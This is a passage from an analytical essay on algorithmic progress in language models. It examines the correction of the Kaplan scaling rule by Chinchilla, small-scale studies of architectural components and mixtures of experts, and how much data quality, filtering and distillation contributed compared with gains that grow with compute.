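Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the change of recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute, and less than 10-fold across much of the compute range that developers use. They used the rounded constants, which exaggerate the gap. With those constants, the penalty is 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and 18-fold at 10²⁴, passing 10-fold at around 2.4 × 10²³, below Gopher's training compute. The new fit lowers the 2023 gain from 3.7-fold to 2.3-fold. Their reconstruction divides a fixed total gain between the transformer and the recipe, so the total would not change, but the recipe's share of it on a log scale would drop from 16% to about 10%.

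They also warn that nobody knows which recipe many developers followed. The published sizes of a few large models suggest that their developers did not follow the Kaplan rule strictly. The rule would have called for more than 700 billion parameters at Gopher's compute budget, with a penalty of about 6. On the new fit, the actual penalties were about 1.6 for GPT-3, 2.0 for Gopher and 2.9 for Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters). Kaplan and colleagues had noted that hardware constraints usually lead researchers to train smaller models for longer than their rule recommends. These penalties rely on one fitted law, but they suggest that correcting the recipe reduced the compute the largest developers needed by a factor of two or three.

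### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule had skewed the OpenAI team's results. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and the OpenAI team had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for every model. Much shorter runs therefore ended before the learning rate had fallen far, and they performed worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

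Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by rebuilding the 2020 set-up and correcting it step by step. They used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and measured loss at budgets from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly the range of the original study. On their main dataset, the power for model size fell as follows.

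| Set-up | Power of C for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup as well | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run as well | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

A second dataset gave nearly the same sequence, from 0.86 to 0.52.

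The last layer of a language model turns its internal numbers into a probability for every possible token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes up much of a small model's compute and very little of a large one's. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding tables out of the model size because the trends then looked cleaner, and they also left out the last layer's compute. In Porian's models, this understates compute by roughly 90% at the smallest sizes and 10% at the largest. The uncounted share shrinks as models grow, so the counted part grows faster than the whole.

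Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 study used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models with small compute budgets could spend their whole run in warmup, and had to train on extra text to get past it. This inflated the best amount of data for small compute budgets, so the best amount seemed to grow only slowly with compute.

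The remaining error came mostly from batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update of its parameters. A fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens left the small models with only a few hundred updates. The OpenAI team had noticed this and adjusted for it mathematically, which lowered its raw estimate of 0.88 to the published 0.73. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the other two errors, they got 0.72.

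DeepMind's team had the right recipe but wrongly blamed the earlier mistake on the learning-rate schedule, which made little difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, attributing the error to extrapolating from the early part of training.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached much of the same diagnosis mainly by algebra. A model's embedding parameters grow in proportion to its width, while its other parameters grow roughly as the cube of the width if depth increases in proportion. They estimated that the two counts are equal at about 10 million parameters each. Assuming that the Chinchilla law was true, they recalculated it without the embeddings, over the range of model sizes in the 2020 study, and got powers of 0.74 to 0.78.

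They then checked this with five models of 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, the largest trained with only about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The power was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Porian and colleagues object that this account misses the warmup problem and reproduces only the adjusted figure of 0.73, not the raw 0.88. Both groups agree on the uncounted compute and found that the schedule mattered little.

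### Could small runs have caught the error?

The history seems to support the premise that researchers need large experiments. A capable team published a rule that fitted its small experiments well, and the rule influenced how other labs spent very large budgets. DeepMind corrected it two years later, and its largest valley experiments used over 100 times as much compute as the largest in Porian's reproduction. Gundlach and colleagues cite this change of recipe as one reason to think that limits on compute also make new gains harder to discover.

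But the later diagnoses needed very little compute. Porian and colleagues extrapolated from runs of at most 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to Chinchilla's budget, about 23,000 times larger, and predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. Tuning the settings and running one full scaling experiment took about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, or 1/1,600 of Gopher's training compute. They report that a much smaller tuning sweep, using 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, would have led them to similar settings.

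They also point out that larger runs tend to remove the same errors without anyone noticing them. The last layer's share of the compute becomes negligible, a fixed warmup becomes short compared with the run, and the exact settings matter less. So in this case, a team could find the right rule either by accounting for everything properly in small runs or by making the runs large enough for the mistakes not to matter. This counts against the claim that research labour cannot replace large experiments, at least for measurement problems like this one.

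However, small runs would have been harder to interpret without hindsight. Both groups knew the result they were trying to reproduce. Porian and colleagues even tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, though they checked for the resulting bias and judged it small. A team in 2020 would have found powers anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, depending on its set-up, and would not have known which was right.

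Poor extrapolation might have been a warning sign that the 2020 settings were bad. In the Porian experiments, a simple formula fitted to the losses extrapolated well only with tuned settings, and the group suggests using this to test whether settings are good. But the errors in the 2020 method partly offset each other. The poor settings raised the loss, and leaving out some of the compute understated how much the runs used, so the resulting curve of loss against compute nearly overlapped the corrected one.

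Once both rules existed, an experiment far below frontier scale was enough to choose between them. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of the size each rule recommended for 10²¹ FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the compute used for Gopher, and the model sized by their own rule did clearly better. On the new fit, the expected difference in loss is 0.033, which is larger than the variation between random starting points. Training Chinchilla then tested the rule at full scale, and also produced the best language model the company had built. A developer that is going to train a large model anyway can use that run to test its recipe, at the risk of wasting some of the run's compute if the recipe is wrong.

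### Recipes since 2022

The Chinchilla recipe has held up well as a description of how to minimise training loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts and found that the main results survived sizeable ones. The results were most sensitive to additive or systematic errors. This fits the diagnosis that the 2020 study erred by leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts, which distorts the counts for small models far more than for large ones.

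However, developers now often depart from the recipe on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on much more text takes more compute to reach the same loss but less to run. A company that wants to run huge numbers of automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips may therefore prefer a ratio far above 20.

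The best division also depends on the model's design and perhaps on the data. Porian and colleagues cite a power of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, a simpler type of network, whose data would need to grow much faster than their size. They also report that DeepSeek found 0.578 on a dataset where they found 0.518, and suspect that DeepSeek had repeated some of the text. A team that invents a new architecture may therefore have to measure a new recipe before it can judge the architecture fairly at scale.

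Mixtures of experts complicate the problem because developers must also choose the number of experts. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that an early study of such models might have underestimated their benefits because, like the 2020 study, it trained every model on the same number of tokens. Gundlach and colleagues mention newer rules for scaling the number of experts as a possible source of further scale-dependent gains, but do not estimate how large those gains are.

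Two recent papers suggest that researchers can still get more information out of small runs by choosing and fitting them better. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that laws fitted to runs with a single ratio of tokens to parameters predict other ratios poorly. In those tests, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and the Kaplan formula 50%. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula whose error in extrapolating to larger models was about two thirds lower than the Chinchilla formula's on one set of runs.

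## Gains that hold at small scale: components, kernels and mixtures of experts

The switch to transformers and the correction of the scaling recipe both became more valuable as training runs grew. Developers have also changed many smaller parts of language models, and some of these changes seem to help at every size. A change is a counterexample to the premise about past gains only if it saves compute in small runs and about as much in large ones. Researchers with little compute would struggle to find a gain that appears only in large runs, and a gain that fades as models grow is of little use at the frontier.

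The premise is only that most of the gain grew with compute, so a few counterexamples do not refute it. However many there are, they would have to account for at least half of the total gain to do so.

### Normalisation, word order and faster kernels

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Training becomes slow or unstable if the numbers grow or shrink too much along the way. Layer normalisation subtracts the list's average from each number and divides the result by the list's standard deviation, so every layer receives numbers of a similar size. A later variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction.

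Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) give the model information about word order, which attention ignores by default. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The product of the current token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much weight the earlier token's value gets. Before this multiplication, RoPE rotates the queries and keys, two numbers at a time, by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query at position m is rotated by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, position affects their product only through (m − n)θ, so the weight depends on how far apart the tokens are. The rotation adds no parameters and almost no computation.

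FlashAttention is a kernel, a low-level program that runs on a chip. It speeds up attention without changing the mathematics. Modern AI chips calculate faster than they can move data in and out of main memory, so they are idle for much of an ordinary attention calculation. FlashAttention reduces this movement by splitting the calculation into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory. Sanderson and colleagues cite speedups of two to four times over a standard implementation.

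### The memory that multi-query attention saves

A language model writes one token at a time. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, it stores them in a cache and reads the whole cache for every new token. The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Take a model with 96 layers, 96 heads in each layer and 128 numbers per head, which has about 175 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.7 gigabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. Writing 64 such texts at once takes 618 gigabytes, well above the 350 gigabytes that the parameters themselves occupy.

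In multi-query attention, each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. The number of heads in the formula drops from 96 to one, so the cache for 64 texts shrinks to 6.4 gigabytes. Researchers can calculate this saving without training a large model, and need a trial run only to check how much quality the model loses by sharing.

Noam Shazeer, who proposed the method in 2019, ran that check on a translation model. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, a twelvefold speedup, while training time barely changed. Translation quality was about the same, though the model predicted text slightly less well.

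Josephson nevertheless uses multi-query attention as his example of a compute-dependent advance. He argues that memory mattered little for the small models of 2019 and that the benefits were not immediately apparent. The memory saving did become more important as models grew, and developers were slow to adopt the method, but Shazeer had already measured a large benefit in a small model.

### The Chicago study

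In the study behind Josephson's post, Sanderson and colleagues classified seven advances as compute-dependent or compute-independent. Compute-independent advances help about equally at low and high compute. The researchers estimated each gain's size from published results.

| Advance | Class | Estimated gain | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Training compute of translation systems |
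| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Training speedup of an early model; chip-hours of two recent ones |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | Model size and time per step; speedup on long texts |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | Training time |
| RoPE | Independent | 1.7 | Sizes of two models with similar scores |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | Training steps of an LSTM |
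| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 (2–4 in time) | Number of operations |

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. In the original version, that number grows as the square root of the text's length, so the last token in a text of 16,384 would attend to about 128 others instead of all of them. The saving therefore depends more on the length of the text than on the size of the model.

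Sanderson and colleagues measure gains inconsistently. They give FlashAttention a gain of 1 because it saves time but not operations, yet they base their upper figures for sparse attention and mixtures of experts on time saved. They also classify methods inconsistently. They count multi-query attention as dependent because its memory savings matter more in large models, but they count FlashAttention as independent even though its speedup in their own experiments rose from 1.28 in a smaller model to 1.51 in a larger one.

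For those experiments, they used nanoGPT, a compact open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every model for 50,000 steps and recorded the unmodified model's final loss. To calculate the gain from a change, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to reach that loss. If the modified model never reached it, they compared how many steps each model needed to reach the modified model's best loss.

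| Change | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million | Loss, 50 million | Loss, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.799 | 3.542 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.836 | 1.421 | 3.725 | 3.498 |
| RoPE | 1.870 | 1.350 | 3.725 | 3.398 |
| FlashAttention | 1.063 | 1.000 | 3.794 | 3.532 |
| All three | 3.483 | 1.800 | 3.656 | 3.287 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.673 | 0.931 | 3.846 | 3.535 |
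| Sparse attention | 0.515 | 0.964 | 3.886 | 3.418 |

The three "independent" changes clearly helped the smaller model, but their combined gain fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. Josephson's post, which describes a single model of about 165 million parameters, mentions only the gain of about 3.5. If the gain kept falling at this rate, it would disappear at around 220 million parameters. This is hard to believe because developers use these methods, or close variants, in far larger models.

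The decline may come from how the study measured gains. The three changes lowered the loss by 0.143 in the smaller model and 0.255 in the larger one, so by that measure they helped more at the larger size. A small model's loss levels off as it nears the limit of what its parameters can learn, and matching even a slight improvement then takes many more training steps. A developer who wanted a lower loss would normally train a larger model instead. Comparing steps at a fixed model size leaves out that option and can exaggerate the gain in small models.

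The results for the two attention variants have a more basic problem, which is that the reported losses and gains conflict. Both variants reached a lower loss than the unmodified model at 110 million parameters, sparse attention by a wide margin. Under the study's formula, any model that does so within 50,000 steps must have a gain of at least 1, but the reported gains are 0.931 and 0.964. Sanderson and colleagues do not explain the conflict. If the losses are right, sparse attention probably had a gain close to RoPE's 1.35. The variants did better in the larger model whether the losses or the gains are correct, but it is unclear whether sparse attention was slightly harmful or clearly useful there.

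FlashAttention gives a rough idea of the noise, because it performs the same calculation as ordinary attention and should not change the loss apart from rounding. Its measured gain of 1.063 suggests that differences of several percent mean little. The two model sizes are also close together, and 50,000 steps is about a twelfth of the number the full-size nanoGPT model takes to converge.

Even a flawless version of this experiment would test the attention variants poorly, because developers use them to reduce the resources needed for each training step or generated token. Counting training steps measures the loss in quality but not the resources saved.

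### Whether 99% of the gain was compute-dependent

Josephson gives no calculation for his figure of "perhaps ~99%", but one can be made from the study's estimates. The gains from the four dependent advances multiply to between 672 and 3,850, compared with 2.8 for RoPE and layer normalisation together.

Without the dependent advances, the total gain would fall from at least 1,900-fold to 2.8-fold, a loss of more than 99%. This may be what Josephson had in mind. But by the same method, removing the two independent advances would cut the total by 65%, so the two shares add up to far more than 100%. When gains multiply, removing any hundredfold improvement cuts the total by 99%, regardless of the other gains.

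When shares are calculated from logarithms so that they add up, the dependent advances account for 86% to 89% of the gain, close to the 88% that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale-dependent changes in their reconstruction. Counting FlashAttention's speedup, as the study does for sparse attention, lowers the range to 73% to 83%.

The result also depends heavily on how the transformer is classified. The transformer does not fit Josephson's definition of a dependent advance, because it gave a large gain even at very small scale in the MIT runs. Moving it to the other class lowers the dependent share to about 47% without FlashAttention. The estimates support the weaker claim that a few large changes to architecture produced most of the gain from the study's seven advances, but they do not show that those changes were useless to anyone with little compute.

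### Changing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested small components more carefully. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time and retuned the learning rate for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. A full run at this size takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

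| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD as the optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU (functions applied inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

All of these gains are less than 2×, but they appear in tiny runs, so they pass the first half of the test. The evidence on the second half is less direct. The group found little difference in scaling between AdamW and SGD, or between its modern transformer and the "retro" version with four older components. It did not test how each component scales separately, and all its runs used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

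The small difference between the fitted exponents, 0.093 and 0.089, implies that the modern transformer's advantage over the retro version grows as about C^0.045. An advantage of 1.33 at 10¹⁵ FLOP would then reach nearly 3 at the 2023 frontier. The experiments don't give much confidence that the gain from these components is growing rather than constant, but even if it is growing, it does so far more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

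The group also found that the gains did not multiply as expected. The separate gains from the four components multiply to 3.55, but changing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33. When the step from the LSTM to the transformer was included, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. This second comparison adds little evidence, because it includes the same four components and falls short by about the same factor of 2.7.

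They suggest that the parts of a modern design work well together, so replacing one with its older version hurts performance more than the older version did in its original design. This makes each newer part look more important than it was.

But the true shortfall may be smaller. The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted across many model sizes. When the group compared individual training runs instead, it found a gain of 2.7 for the four components together, much closer to 3.55. In the Chicago experiments, which added changes to a plain model instead of removing them from a modern one, the combined gain was also close to the product of the separate gains. For layer normalisation, RoPE and FlashAttention in the smaller model, that product was 3.65 and the measured gain was 3.48.

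How well small gains combine matters for automated research, because many small improvements could in principle replace a few large ones. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. Ten 1.2-fold improvements would give a 6.2-fold gain if they multiplied fully, and less if they overlapped.

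Gundlach and colleagues estimate that published innovations yield a total gain of about 76 times at small scale. They multiply the factor of 7.9 they measured by other studies' estimates of 2 for mixtures of experts, 1.6 for tokenizers and 3 for better datasets. Most of the 7.9 comes from replacing the LSTM, and all the other gains multiply to about 13.

### Mixtures of experts

The largest disagreement is about mixtures of experts. Each layer of an ordinary (dense) transformer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, and the feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many networks of the same size or smaller, called experts, and adds a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have many more parameters without using much more compute per token.

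Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixtures of experts as a constant factor of 2, which they describe as a conservative bound. They base it on other people's comparisons because these models are hard to build and measure at very small scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) analyses when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents. In those cases, the gain would stay roughly constant across scales.

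Aidan Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixtures of experts shrinks with scale, and that dense models would overtake them at very large sizes. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) attributes this result to Clark's team having trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Mixtures of experts need more training text to do well, so a fixed amount puts them at a growing disadvantage as models get larger.

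Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of training text and the size of the experts in over 100 runs, on models with up to 3.7 billion total parameters. According to their fitted law, a mixture of experts trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and this multiple exceeds 40 when the mixture of experts is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

These figures should be treated with caution because the largest runs used at most about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the second figure is an extrapolation across more than five orders of magnitude. The fitted law also has a loss floor of only 0.47, while most estimates for web text are between about 1.7 and 2.0. Floors vary with the text and the tokenizer, but the law predicts losses near 1.4 for the largest models, which may be lower than any model could reach.

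A team at the Chinese company Ant Group found a smaller gain that grows somewhat faster. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, mostly with budgets between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At every budget, models that used a smaller fraction of their experts per token reached a lower loss. They summarise the gain as

gain = Â^(a + d log C + β log G + γ (log G)²)

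Here C is training compute, G measures how finely the model divides its experts, and Â is an adjusted version of the fraction of experts in use. The fitted constants are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, β = −0.117 and γ = 0.0167.

A model that uses 3.1% of its experts per token has an Â of 0.0473. If G is 12, the exponent at 10²² FLOP is −0.649, so the gain is 0.0473^(−0.649), or 7.2. This calculation uses base-10 logarithms for compute and base-2 for G, and these bases reproduce the team's headline result. Every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6.

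| Budget (FLOP) | Gundlach and colleagues | Tian and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 2 | 2.9 | – |
| 10²⁰ | 2 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 10²² | 2 | 7.2 | about 26 (interpolated) |
| 10²⁵ | 2 | 15 (extrapolated) | about 40 (extrapolated) |

Ant Group's team tested the prediction for 10²² FLOP by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture of experts that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one scale, but a single comparison cannot confirm that the gain grows with scale.

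The fourfold gap between the two studies at 10²⁰ FLOP is harder to explain. Krajewski's models used a smaller fraction of their experts, but putting that fraction into the Ant Group formula raises the gain only to about 5.5. The studies may have tuned their dense models differently, and they fitted different kinds of curves. Tian and colleagues also cite a comparison between finished models that gives a lower gain, roughly 2.5. DeepSeekMoE uses 2.8 billion parameters per token and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion.

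Forethought cites both scaling studies as evidence that the MIT reconstruction understates the importance of scale. Replacing the constant gain of 2 with the Ant Group estimate would raise the reconstructed total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 12,500, much closer to the historical estimate of 22,000. Krajewski's law would raise it to about 45,000, about twice the historical estimate. But both studies describe designs that developers worked out mostly after 2023, so a gain of 2 could still be about right for the models in the historical record.

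Only part of the gain from mixtures of experts depends on scale. The gain grows with compute C as about C^0.10 on the Ant Group formula and about C^0.06 on Krajewski's law, so five orders of magnitude more compute multiplies it by about three or two, respectively. Over the same range, the MIT fits imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 90. Mixtures of experts already save a useful amount of compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below frontier scale. Sanderson and colleagues class them as compute-dependent partly because they expect routing and engineering overhead to cancel much of the benefit in small models, but the loss measurements at small compute budgets are evidence against this.

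But mixtures of experts do need extra memory and time, most of which a count of operations leaves out. Ant Group's mixture of experts needs about a seventh of the dense model's compute but nearly three times as much memory to hold its parameters. Krajewski and colleagues found that dividing the experts too finely made training slower in practice, because routing took up the time saved. A company with a fixed stock of chips also has a fixed amount of memory, so its real saving could be well below sevenfold.

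## Gains from data, post-training and reasoning

Transformers, scaling recipes and mixtures of experts change how developers build a model or use its training compute. Researchers can measure such changes by training models on the same text and comparing the loss. This comparison leaves out the changes developers made to the text over the same years, and the long stages of further training they added after the model had learned to predict text.

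Many estimates of algorithmic progress include better data, because analysts usually work out how much of the improvement in AI models came from extra compute and count the rest as algorithmic progress. If better data accounts for most of the rest, the premise that most past gains grew with compute could hold for architecture but not for progress as a whole.

### Millidge's case for data

Drawing on his experience in the field, Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should treat data as a third source of progress, separate from compute and algorithms. He thinks very few recent algorithmic changes had a massive effect. His main exceptions are reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between initial training and post-training, and he thinks both depend heavily on data. By his account, core architectures and training methods hardly changed between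 2022 and 2024, while companies moved from almost uncurated web pages towards specialised, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about.

His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. They have nearly identical architectures and training set-ups, yet Qwen3 performs far better, and he credits its data for almost all of the difference. But Qwen3's dataset is also bigger, and training a model of a given size on more tokens takes more compute, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data quality. He also points to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, most of it apparently from AI laboratories. This spending suggests that laboratories value the data highly, but it does not show how much the data reduces the compute they need.

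Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child who has prepared for an exam for years will outscore an equally able child who has never seen such questions. Likewise, a model trained on huge numbers of synthetic maths problems and multiple-choice questions will do well on benchmarks made of similar questions. How much a model appears to gain from data may therefore depend heavily on the test.

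Anson Ho partly agrees. In his essay for Epoch AI, he finds synthetic data and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) the most persuasive part of the argument. He also thinks better data is the more likely reason capabilities kept rising over the previous year without much growth in training compute. However, some studies of past progress tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress, so he is not convinced that these techniques explain enough of it.

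The 2025 version of the MIT reconstruction explained all but a factor of about three of the historical 22,000-fold gain, which might seem to leave little room for data. A reader of Millidge's essay raised this interpretation but doubted it, since both figures concern loss and better data may improve task performance more than it lowers loss. A coauthor of the MIT paper replied that the group does not claim that data makes up the remaining gap, and agreed that nobody understands well how loss relates to task performance.

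### Old and new data, old and new recipes

Millidge proposed training an old and a new architecture on an old and a new dataset, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. An experiment published in September 2026 did nearly this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it used one open model recipe (an architecture with its optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

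They trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and searched for the best model size at each. Every run used the same tokenizer and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each point on the scaling curves uses at least three random seeds, while each of the 49 combinations in the full grid, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, was run once. Because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

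At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The data gain was therefore 3.24 times the recipe gain. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

Multiplying the separate gains from the two changes, 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold, gives 44-fold, which overstates their combined effect. The experimenters estimate the joint improvement at 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They still call the two kinds of gain mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. These findings are compatible because effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute. A given number of points takes less extra compute where scores rise more steeply with compute.

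The design also leaves out the two changes that dominate the MIT reconstruction. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs came before the starting point. The search for the best model size gave every recipe a good split between parameters and data, which removes the error in the Kaplan rule. The result therefore does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues. It shows that between 2019 and 2025, in small runs, better data saved more compute than the smaller improvements to the transformer.

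The experimenters warn that their runs were too small to reveal many scale-dependent gains. Some changes to normalisation, for example, mainly keep large models stable during training. The experimenters suspect that model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible. They also expect data quality to matter less in larger models, which have spare capacity for poor text.

The choice of benchmark also matters. The Pile, a dataset that includes academic papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They expect the Pile to outperform OpenWebText at larger scales because OpenWebText is so small.

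### Whether data gains persist in larger runs

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, made dataset designs easier to compare by giving researchers a common pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Its own filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps roughly 1% to 2% of the raw text. A simple classifier picks documents that resemble examples of good writing, including popular explanations from Reddit. The project's researchers chose those examples by training models on the data that different candidates selected and comparing the models' benchmark scores.

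*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks web documents by how closely they resemble practice questions from the benchmarks. The comparison with other filters used over 500 models. From 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, DCLM-Baseline and another strong filter needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute as the new method to reach the same average score on ten benchmarks. The advantage persisted at 6 × 10²² FLOP, where a 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.5% with the new method and 64.8% with DCLM-Baseline. This is good evidence of a data gain that holds over several orders of magnitude of compute.

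Part of the gain comes from specialisation, as Millidge's exam comparison would suggest. On 39 other benchmarks, the same model scored 44.2%, behind DCLM-Baseline's 46.3%. A model targeted at those 39 benchmarks instead scored 46.4% on them and 65.0% on the original ten, about level with DCLM-Baseline on both. The saving relative to unfiltered text varied between tasks, from 1.8-fold on Winogrande, a test of language understanding, to 10.4-fold on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

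How strictly to filter depends on scale. Keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, while the fitted trend favours the top 30% at 10²³. The fitted rule is

percentage kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

If extrapolated, this rule reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a scale current developers can reach. But the data do not extend that far, and the researchers say a different curve might fit better at extreme scales. The text had also been partly cleaned beforehand, so keeping all of it would not mean training on the raw web.

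In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared training on raw and filtered web text. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but in models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any of the five filtered versions. Large models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled at random.

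The likely reason is that filtering leaves less text, which then has to be repeated more often. The RefinedWeb filter, for example, keeps 13% of the sample, or about 87 million tokens. A training run of 10 billion tokens goes through that text about 115 times, compared with 15 times for the full sample. A model learns less each time it sees the same text, so training on the full sample catches up despite its lower quality. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had found the same reversal in models trained on images and captions.

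Unfiltered text took longer to beat RefinedWeb when the samples were larger. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues project that it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP for the whole 240-trillion-token pool, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs. They extrapolated from samples no larger than 1/24,000 of the pool.

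Unlike the transformer's benefit, which grows with scale, the benefit of filtering is therefore easy to see in small runs and shrinks in large ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips could still benefit from filtering, since its largest runs would stay far below the projected reversal, but it should expect less than the 12-fold gain found in small experiments.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

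In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Ho's example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. By the usual measure, this is a 30- to 40-fold saving in compute.

The saving looks so large because training compute figures normally include only the student's training. A developer who must first train BERT uses 1.03 times BERT's compute in total. If one teacher serves n students, the average compute per student is 1/n + 0.03 of BERT's, which falls below a tenth only with 15 or more students. When a larger model writes synthetic data for a smaller one, the larger model's compute is left out in the same way.

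Ho points out that distillation is also limited by the models that already exist. If nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce existing capabilities with less compute, but it can't reach higher ones at 10²⁵ FLOP. He therefore considers it less relevant to frontier models, though he sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

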